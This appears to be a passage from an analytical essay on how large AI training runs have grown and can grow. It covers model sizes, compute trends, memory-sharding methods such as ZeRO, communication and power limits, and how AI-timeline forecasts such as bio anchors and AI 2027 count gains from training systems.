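Open models have grown since then. Kimi K2 reached a trillion parameters in July 2025, and a year later Kimi K3 passed DeepSeek's V4 Pro to become the largest open model (Willison, 2026). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a 2026 commentary, reports Moonshot's complaint that most open models had stayed near a trillion parameters.

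Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, is one of them. It has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 4,000 chips in about two months, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

Even Kimi K3 has only 1.75 times as many total parameters as Google's Switch Transformer from January 2021. Active parameters and training data have changed far more. The models people use have also become larger. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the average size of a downloaded open model rose from 0.8 billion parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025. Reasons include mixture-of-experts designs and quantization, which stores a finished model's parameters in fewer bits.

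Most of this recent growth comes from adding experts, the kind of growth that full sharding helps least. In the Allen Institute's early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token barely changed. Tao and colleagues therefore replaced FSDP, which they had used for dense models, with expert and pipeline parallelism, but still divided the optimizer states among chips. In a short test, the new software ran a model with 2.38 trillion parameters, almost as large as Kimi K3. None of their tests used more than 512 chips.

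The sizes of the strongest closed models are much less certain. In 2026, Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI estimated them from how well models answered 1,400 questions about obscure facts. He fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models of known size and extended it to closed models, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found that the code counted negative scores on groups of questions as zero, which mostly helped small models. In addition, over 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters. They took the drop as a sign that the method was unreliable and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

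Elon Musk has given parameter counts for xAI's models. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) puts Grok 4.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters and quotes Musk on a successor with 2 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports 6 trillion for a later model. At 1.5 trillion, Grok 4.5 was still slightly smaller than GPT-4 was by Erdil's estimate. Without sizes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, nobody can say whether Erdil's first forecast was right.

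### The growth of training compute

Training compute has kept growing while model sizes have levelled off or grown slowly. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, an increase of about 10,000-fold. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year.

In a separate analysis of the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.2-fold a year and split this growth into three components:

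| Component | Growth a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

*Shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates, because the components multiply.*

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the measured 4.2, because Epoch AI lacks the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the measured 4.2. Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have lengthened more slowly, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI.

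Hardware utilization would be a fourth component, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models. In those models, utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year (range 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth in compute. At the measured rates, utilization would grow 1.8-fold over six years and total compute about 5,000-fold. Even if memory-saving methods caused the whole rise in utilization, their direct effect on compute growth would be small.

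Memory-efficient data parallelism could have had a larger effect by letting developers use more chips. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, model size about doubles each year. Memory per chip grew more slowly, about 1.4-fold a year from Nvidia's V100 with 32 GB in 2018 to AMD's MI300X with 192 GB in 2023. At roughly these rates, models would soon have outgrown the chips in ordinary data parallelism, which keeps a full copy of the model on each chip.

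The number of chips grows 1.69-fold a year, so if the model states are divided among them, each chip's share of a model that doubles in size every year grows only about 1.2-fold a year. That is slower than the growth in memory per chip. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, model size would have grown about 2.7-fold a year and each chip's share about 1.6-fold, so memory would have become tighter every year even if the states were fully divided. These figures apply to dense models; mixture-of-experts models can grow faster in total size for the same compute.

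Continued growth therefore required some way to divide the model states, although the Chinchilla rule helped by slowing the growth in model size. But the calculation applies equally to ZeRO stage 3 and to tensor and pipeline parallelism, so it cannot show how much longer developers would have needed, or how much smaller their clusters would have been, with model parallelism alone.

Epoch AI's split does not isolate ZeRO's contribution either. The number of chips rose because budgets and chip supply grew, as well as because software could use more chips at once. ZeRO's contribution would be somewhere within the 40% for more chips, together with that of every other parallelism method.

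Timing does little to isolate ZeRO's effect, because too much changed at once. Between September 2019 and May 2020, researchers published Megatron-LM, ZeRO, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and GPT-3, and Nvidia announced the A100. Any of these could have caused faster growth afterward. Epoch AI's results change little whether its analysis starts in 2017, 2018 or 2019, but these periods overlap too much to show whether growth changed when ZeRO appeared.

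The datasets also include only models that developers finished and published. If a team chose 10 billion parameters because 30 billion would not fit, the record contains only the smaller model. A better test would compare similar teams that adopted ZeRO at different times, but most developers do not publish enough about their software, budgets and rejected designs for this.

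## Projections of how large training runs can become

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Projections of how long this can last differ mainly in what they predict will limit growth first, such as money, chips, electricity or the speed at which chips exchange data. Memory per chip, the constraint that ZeRO addressed, is not the final limit in any of them.

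### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used for the largest AI systems was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon end this growth.

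One cost projection extended the growth trend in training compute and applied the rental price of Google's TPUs. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $450 million to train. By June 2026, training one model would have cost more than the annual output of the US economy. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, costs would have passed that mark only 11 months later, in May 2027.

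They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. If the old trend had continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would have required every chip in every data center for three years. They expected their supply estimate to be too high, and it was. It included 28 million Nvidia chips a year, while Epoch AI later cited a report of 2.64 million for 2022.

Lohn and Musser write that data parallelism, in which each processor stores a full copy of the model, "is no longer possible" for the largest models. Developers therefore have to split the model across processors, which must pass their results to one another. Managing this communication was "arguably the main impediment" to larger models.

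This account describes ordinary data parallelism correctly but omits the sharded kind, such as ZeRO, which Microsoft had offered since 2020. Its own example of a split model, Megatron-Turing, used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software. The omission doesn't weaken its point about traffic, because ZeRO stage 3 also increases communication to save memory.

Training runs did fall behind the old trend. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The trend would have reached that size in September 2022, almost three years before Grok 4 came out. By mid-2026 it would have reached about 5 × 10³⁰ operations, 10,000 times as many.

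Growth in training compute slowed much less than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought future progress would depend more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, yet training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, on training one model. No developer has reported a run that expensive, but Anthropic's computing power and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

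Traffic between processors also did not stop developers from building larger clusters. Lohn and Musser cited experts who doubted that developers could spread transformer training over many more processors, but xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 chips, ten times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Their forecast for GPT-4 was closer on compute than on size. They assumed 17.5 trillion parameters and at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the actual run used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Erdil estimates that the model had a tenth as many parameters as they assumed. They had used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which favored large models trained on relatively little text.

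### How traffic grows with the number of chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out at what size communication would become a serious obstacle. They simplify a language model to L layers, each with two matrix multiplications, because these take up most of the arithmetic. The layers have width h and a larger inner width f. The model has Ψ parameters, and each batch contains b tokens. In one training step, all the chips together receive this many numbers:

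| Method | What it splits | Numbers received per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, D copies | Batch | 2Ψ(D − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism, T chips per layer | Width of the layers | About 8bL√(hfT) |
| Pipeline parallelism, P stages | Sequence of layers | 2bh(P − 1) |
| Expert parallelism, X groups | Experts | 2bh(L − 1)(X − 1)/X |

*The tensor formula applies when many chips share a layer. The pipeline formula assumes one continuous group of layers per stage.*

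Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite ZeRO stage 1 as a way to divide the optimizer states. It adds no traffic, so it leaves the first row unchanged.

The table shows why developers should combine the methods. Combining them adds their traffic together but multiplies the number of chips they use. Suppose two methods each generate one unit of traffic for every part they create. Using 10,000 chips would generate 10,000 units with one method alone, but only 200 if each method split the work 100 ways.

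The most efficient mix of data, pipeline and tensor parallelism for training a dense model on a large cluster uses more of all three as the cluster grows. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, should grow fastest because its traffic rises only with the square root of the number of chips per layer. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would use twice as many data-parallel copies, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many chips per layer.

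For the same model and batch, each chip would then do a sixteenth of the arithmetic and receive about an eighth of the data, so traffic per operation would only double. With data parallelism alone, each chip would receive as much data as before, so traffic per operation would rise 16-fold. Stage 3 had this problem in Nvidia's tests, where doubling the number of chips eventually stopped increasing speed.

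Combining the methods only delays the problem. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the training compute, and so about 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But a batch of the same size takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

When chips multiply smaller pieces of matrices, moving data takes longer relative to the arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers to or from memory. Halving the width cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. On an H100 working in 8 bits, the matrices need to be about 900 numbers wide to keep the chip busy.

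### The minimum time for a training run

Some steps in training have to happen one after another, because each layer depends on the output of the layer before it and each batch depends on the parameters updated by the previous batch. Adding chips can shorten each step only until the fixed delays of starting a calculation and sending a message account for all of its time.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They doubled this to allow for delays in the network. With two multiplications per layer in each direction and 20 training tokens per parameter, the shortest possible training time is:

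4L × t × 20Ψ/b

The delay per multiplication is t, the time for one batch is 4L × t, and the number of batches is 20Ψ/b. With 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2 billion batches fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. A larger run would take more than three months regardless of the number of chips.

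Utilization falls long before this "latency wall". In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of three-month runs, it dropped below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at between about 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ operations, depending on the chip. The best guess was 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 40 times the compute of Grok 4.

According to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI's summary of the same work, the limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100. The H100 computes much faster, but its memory and network speeds increased less. Developers can still train models beyond the limit by adding chips, but they use each chip less efficiently.

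These estimates are optimistic in some respects. They assume that chips never fail and that mixture-of-experts models send the same number of tokens to each expert. They also leave out the part of the attention calculation that compares tokens with one another, which adds to the data a chip has to move.

### Why the size of memory matters little at this scale

This model's results depend heavily on the speed of a chip's memory but hardly on its capacity. In a run of fixed duration, the number of chips has to grow with the square of the parameter count, while the model states grow only in proportion to the parameter count, so larger runs have more memory left over.

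A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would train a dense model with about 15 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states would take 240 TB, which would fit on 3,000 chips with 80 GB each. Completing the run in three months would take about 5 million H100s at half their 16-bit peak speed. Those chips would have 400,000 TB of memory combined, so 100 copies of the model states would fill only 6% of it.

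Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this surplus to save time. They assume developers don't need to recompute activations, and allow a pipeline schedule that removes idle time but needs about twice as much memory. On very large clusters, each copy of the model might fit in the small, fast caches inside the processors, which would then not have to reload the parameters from main memory for every microbatch.

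Full sharding would let such a cluster use data parallelism alone without running out of memory. But the chips would then have to fetch parameters for almost every layer, which brings back the network delays. Splitting the batch alone also can't keep millions of chips busy, because a batch of 4 million tokens has less than one token for each of 5 million chips. Even with unlimited memory, developers would have to split the model to give every chip some work.

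Today's published training runs are much smaller than the projected ones and are still short of memory. Moonshot, for instance, rejected a pipeline schedule for Kimi K2 because it needed too much memory. Mixture-of-experts models also have far more parameters than dense models for the same compute, so they need larger clusters before memory becomes plentiful.

### Assumptions that move the limits

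The estimates are very sensitive to batch size and model shape. In the simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of b × time/L. Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers therefore raises the limit fourfold:

| Change in assumptions | Largest efficient run (operations) |
|---|---|
| None: dense model, H100 chips, three months | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Nine months instead of three | About 2 × 10²⁹ |
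| Batch size follows Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Fast server links between all chips, and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size follows a 2024 formula from DeepSeek | 3 × 10³³ |

*The second row is calculated from the simplified formula, and the others come from the simulations.*

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. For a dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations, this gives a critical batch size of about 27 million tokens. The formula that Zhang, Morwani and colleagues fitted to much smaller models gives about 110 million tokens and raises the limit on the size of training runs by two orders of magnitude.

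Some published runs already use larger batches than the baseline assumes. For a run the size of Llama 3.1, the baseline gives a batch of about 9 million tokens, but Meta used 16 million. This suggests that 2 × 10²⁸ is too low as a practical limit, though it doesn't prove the assumption wrong, because developers can exceed the critical batch size and accept some waste.

There is less evidence on model shape. A wide model with few layers is easier to spread over many chips than a narrow, deep one. The baseline assumes that the number of layers grows with model size as it did in DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which did not test whether fewer layers would work as well. If depth could stay roughly constant as models grow, training runs could be many orders of magnitude larger before reaching the latency wall.

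Better hardware would help less unless several parts improved together, because faster links would not shorten the fixed delays and shorter delays would not relieve congestion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better connections could extend efficient training by at most two orders of magnitude, though their most optimistic hardware simulation gives more than three. They consider larger batches more promising.

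Money may run out first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Power, chips and data up to 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. This would take the largest run from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁹. The study estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

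| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between and within chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

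Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, with power as the tightest constraint and chips next. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 MW. The larger run would take 5,000 times as many operations, but more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer training would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

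The estimate for data is the least certain. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations under the Chinchilla rule. Images and video might triple the supply and allow a run about ten times as large, but Epoch AI was unsure how much they would improve a model's reasoning. The estimate excludes AI-generated text, which could raise the limit further.

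Epoch AI's main result, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall. Epoch AI's study includes delays inside a cluster but does not treat the cluster's bandwidth as a separate constraint. The two projections are still compatible. Epoch AI allows runs of up to nine months, which raises the efficient limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP under the simplified formula. Developers could also use larger batches or accept lower utilization.

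Epoch AI's assumption that the developer with the most chips would devote about a quarter of the world's AI computing power to a single run now looks generous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the supply at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. However, the earlier projection also assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, which may be too low. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

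### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. A developer can rent chips worth under $30 million almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years to build. An investment of $300 billion could require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

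Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to this wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits push the projected date to about 2035.

The argument applies to all of a company's chips, not directly to its largest training run. Training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers assigned a larger share of their chips to training. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

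Spending on compute has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices.

The largest training runs are harder to track because developers rarely disclose their size. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training the largest 2026 models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. It projects 2 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028, with too little data to make full use of that compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall at that scale.

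Developers may also choose not to train the largest model they can. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that developers put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

### Training across distant sites

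Developers can get around the power limit at one site by spreading a run over several sites. The simplest arrangement resembles hybrid sharding. Each site holds a complete set of model states, so the sites exchange only gradients. A site large enough to reach its power limit has plenty of memory for a full copy.

Epoch AI's 2030 study calculated how signal delay would limit a training run spread across US data centers. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km fiber loop connecting the major sites. With two trips around the loop per batch, a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, so distance alone is not a serious obstacle.

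Bandwidth is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, exchanging 8-bit gradients through a single 51.2 Tbit/s network switch takes about 5 seconds per batch. This would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI expected many switches and more fiber to make bandwidth 80 to 400 times as high by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ operations. It considered the extra fiber cheap compared with the chips.

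Some developers already train models across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, and cites Grok 3 as a model trained at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

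In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Training runs may stop getting longer around 2027, and Epoch AI suggests developers could respond by using more clusters at once.

A second approach reduces how often the sites communicate. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version that tolerates failures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary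 training and matched its quality on standard tests.

Over such links, an ordinary all-reduce of this model's 16-bit gradients would take one to three minutes per step, so the saving is large. But the model was tiny by frontier standards. Separate training also changes how the model learns, so the result may not carry over to models a hundred times larger.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest decentralized training runs were growing about 20-fold a year and that frontier-scale training over the internet was technically feasible. But Epoch AI considered volunteers with home computers unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

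### From memory to communication and supply

In 2019, memory limited ordinary data parallelism to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Developers had to split larger models across chips, which partly caused the traffic between chips that worried Lohn and Musser in 2022. In the clusters that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled, developers split the model mainly to keep millions of chips busy. Epoch AI expects power and chip supply to limit training at about the same scale or sooner.

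Memory still affects these newer constraints indirectly. Production of high-bandwidth memory, the kind used on AI chips, was one of two main bottlenecks in Epoch AI's estimate of chip supply. Training methods that need less memory could in principle let the same supply equip more chips, but chips also need this memory for its speed. Running a finished model also takes memory, and *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong discussion, speculates that developers choose model sizes to fit the servers that will run them.

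Another memory saving as large as ZeRO's would probably do little to increase the size of the largest dense training runs. By contrast, doubling the usable batch size would allow about four times as much training compute at the same efficiency, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates, if developers could also obtain the chips and power.

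## How forecasts of advanced AI count gains in training systems

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities often start from training compute, multiply it by a factor for better algorithms, and estimate when the product will be large enough. Gains from training systems such as ZeRO are hard to place in this scheme because ZeRO changes which models a cluster can train and how fast, whereas a better algorithm changes how much a model learns from each operation. Depending on how a forecaster measures compute, the same gain can be counted as hardware progress, software progress, both or neither.

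### Where a memory gain enters

The training compute of a run is the product of four terms:

C = N × F × u × t

Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, calculates training compute for models whose developers have described their hardware by multiplying the number of chips (N), the peak speed of each chip (F), the hardware utilization (u) and the length of the run (t). Peak speed depends on the number format, which the researchers sometimes have to guess. They put typical utilization for large runs at 30% to 50%, partly because of memory bottlenecks and network delays. If a developer doesn't report utilization, they estimate it from comparable models of the same period.

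Memory is not one of the four terms, but saving it can affect a training run in three ways:

- It allows a larger model. C need not change, because a developer can train a larger model on less text with the same number of operations. The gain lies in what those operations achieve.
- It can raise utilization, because free memory makes room for more data on each chip. On 128 chips, Rajbhandari and colleagues measured less than 20 teraFLOP/s per chip for the largest model that fitted with ordinary data parallelism, compared with an average of over 40 for models trained with ZeRO. Batch size probably explains part of the difference. The largest model without ZeRO ran with one sequence per chip, while a slightly larger one with ZeRO ran with 24.
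- It can make more chips worth using, by making room for a larger model on which to spend the extra compute. N then rises, and in a breakdown of the trend this looks like higher spending.

### A worked example with 400 chips

The cluster in the first ZeRO paper shows how the memory limit compares with the limit set by compute. Its 400 chips, with 32 GB each, together sustained about 15 petaFLOP/s on models of 8 to 100 billion parameters. This example assumes the same speed for all sizes. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster performs

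400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

At six operations per parameter per token, about 1.2 × 10^23 operations are enough to train a model with 65 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute is enough to train a model with 31 billion parameters.

| What sets the limit | Largest model (billion parameters) |
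|---|---|
| Memory, ordinary data parallelism | 2 |
| Memory, with 16-way tensor parallelism | 32 |
| Memory, with 16-way tensor parallelism and ZeRO stage 1 | 114 |
| Memory, ZeRO stage 3 | 800 |
| 90 days of compute, 300 billion tokens | 65 |
| 90 days of compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 31 |

*Memory limits are theoretical and leave no room for activations.*

With ordinary data parallelism alone, memory was the tighter limit. To use 90 days of compute, a model with 2 billion parameters would have to train on 9.7 trillion tokens, almost 5,000 per parameter, and on 32 times as much text as GPT-3 did. The chips could be just as busy, but the model would be too small to benefit much from most of their work.

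Tensor parallelism raises the theoretical limit to about the size that Chinchilla's ratio recommends for this cluster, but Microsoft reported a lower practical limit of 20 billion parameters for that set-up. Stage 1 was enough to reach the recommended size, and the 65-billion-parameter model would also have fit in memory.

Stage 3 can fit models in memory that are far too large for the cluster to train in a reasonable time. Training a model with 800 billion parameters would take three years on 300 billion tokens, and about 160 years on 20 tokens per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected a trillion-parameter model to take over a year to train, so they first built only the parts of ZeRO needed for models of around 100 billion parameters.

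Memory had limited model size, and dividing it raised that limit 400-fold, from 2 billion to 800 billion parameters, but compute soon became the tighter limit. The largest model the cluster could train in 90 days grew only 16- to 32-fold, and at most about twofold for a team that already used tensor parallelism. A forecaster who used the 400-fold increase to measure AI progress would greatly overstate the gain.

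### What counts as algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how forecasters convert training compute into effective compute. They plot capability against training compute. A new technique, such as better filtering of the training data, shifts the curve so that reaching a given capability takes less compute. If the technique halves the compute needed, the efficiency gain is 2, and a model trained with it has effective compute equal to twice its training compute.

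By this definition, ZeRO brings no gain for a model that would fit in memory without it. It performs the same arithmetic as ordinary data parallelism, so the same number of operations gives the same capability. But a developer limited by memory to 2 billion parameters could use ZeRO to train a larger model, which would get more capability from the same compute. That gain would count as algorithmic progress even though the learning algorithm had not changed.

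*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of compute in AI forecasts, describes an early measurement by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute newer neural networks needed in training to match the accuracy that AlexNet, a network from 2012, had reached on the image-recognition test ImageNet. The amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Because the method counts operations, it leaves out most of what a better training system contributes.

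Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute had grown overall, in an analysis they called highly speculative. They attributed a 37,500-fold increase to "spending/parallelization" without dividing it between the two. They got this figure by taking the 300,000-fold growth in compute that OpenAI had found for 2012 to 2018 and dividing it by eight to account for better chips. None of the increase can come from ZeRO, which was introduced later.

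Estimates based on benchmark scores are also weak because training compute and algorithms improved over the same years. Fitting scores against compute alone therefore attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute. Gains from training systems can be counted as either compute or algorithmic progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast built on effective compute is Cotra's (2020) draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons such as the computation done by the human brain. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

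The second part of *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes how she calculated what developers could afford. She multiplied three factors, each of which grows exponentially at first and then levels off:

| Factor | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | Double every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold increase by 2100 |
| Spending on one training run | Rises to as much as 1% of the largest economy's annual output |
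| Algorithmic progress | Halves the compute needed every 2 to 3 years, up to a total gain of 10- to 100,000-fold |

Parallelism and memory affect the first factor rather than counting as separate ones, because Cotra assumed that training runs use about a third of the chips' peak speed. That was realistic for the time, since Turing-NLG also ran at a third of the peak.

Cotra outlined how operations per dollar could rise 144-fold in about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6, and three kinds of savings in development and production a factor of 2 each. The factor of 6 includes lower-precision arithmetic and faster communication between chips. It covers hardware improvements, so it excludes software such as ZeRO.

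Cotra's forecast holds utilization constant at a third, which implicitly assumes that engineers will keep solving the memory and communication problems that larger clusters bring. This is a strong assumption because the forecast allows spending on a training run to grow from about $1 million, the cost of the most expensive published run at the time, to 1% of US output, which was about $200 billion in 2020. Much of that increase would have to go into more chips working together. The forecast therefore depends on progress in parallelism but has no input for it.

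Uncertainty about the other inputs is much larger. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra's estimates of the compute needed span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra said she spent most of her time on those estimates and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Her median date was 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says that dates around the 2050s no longer look plausible.

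### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach to include the effect of AI on AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes a framework in which capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. In this framework, better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware and software research, and this leads to better AI. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, defines effective compute as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

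The model divides research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate a given share of them. It then converts research effort into gains in software efficiency, each harder to find than the last. A method like ZeRO could count as a result of software research or as an increase in available compute. Both are consistent with these descriptions.

The model's "parallelization penalty" parameter applies to researchers working at the same time, not to chips running in parallel. Doubling the research effort less than doubles the useful input, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With a value of 0.7, twice the effort counts as 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times the input. A discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares model results at that value, with full automation arriving in 2027 under aggressive settings for the other parameters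 and in 2040 under Davidson's best guesses.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a related model that simulates the whole economy, including how investment in hardware and software research improves the efficiency of chips and algorithms. It also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly. These costs represent the difficulty of building up production. The model's description does not separately cover the difficulty of training one model on many chips.

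*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which compares several forecasting methods, reports that GATE gives 2034 with median settings. It also reports that Davidson's model, which originally gave 2040, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because compute and algorithms had both improved faster than he expected. The update brought the model closer to actual growth but did not identify which training methods had contributed to that growth.

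### AI 2027 and its successor

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research within a few years. The forecasting model behind it gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. In December 2025, its developers at the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put that milestone at 2032. They wrote that only some of the new model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

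The new model estimates how much effective compute advanced AI needs by extrapolating a benchmark from METR, an AI evaluation organization, instead of using the human brain. The benchmark measures how long a human would need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete. The developers expected that growth in compute might slow because of limits on chip production, investment and energy. They did not list memory or the difficulty of coordinating chips among these limits.

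Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected training compute to grow more slowly than it had in the past.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate the effective compute needed for automated coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Both rely on measured results, which already include any past gains from better training systems.

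The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now also simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. A faster training system would instead help by shortening the training itself. The update also questions measuring progress by training compute at all, calling the idea that a single number determines capability "increasingly fraught".

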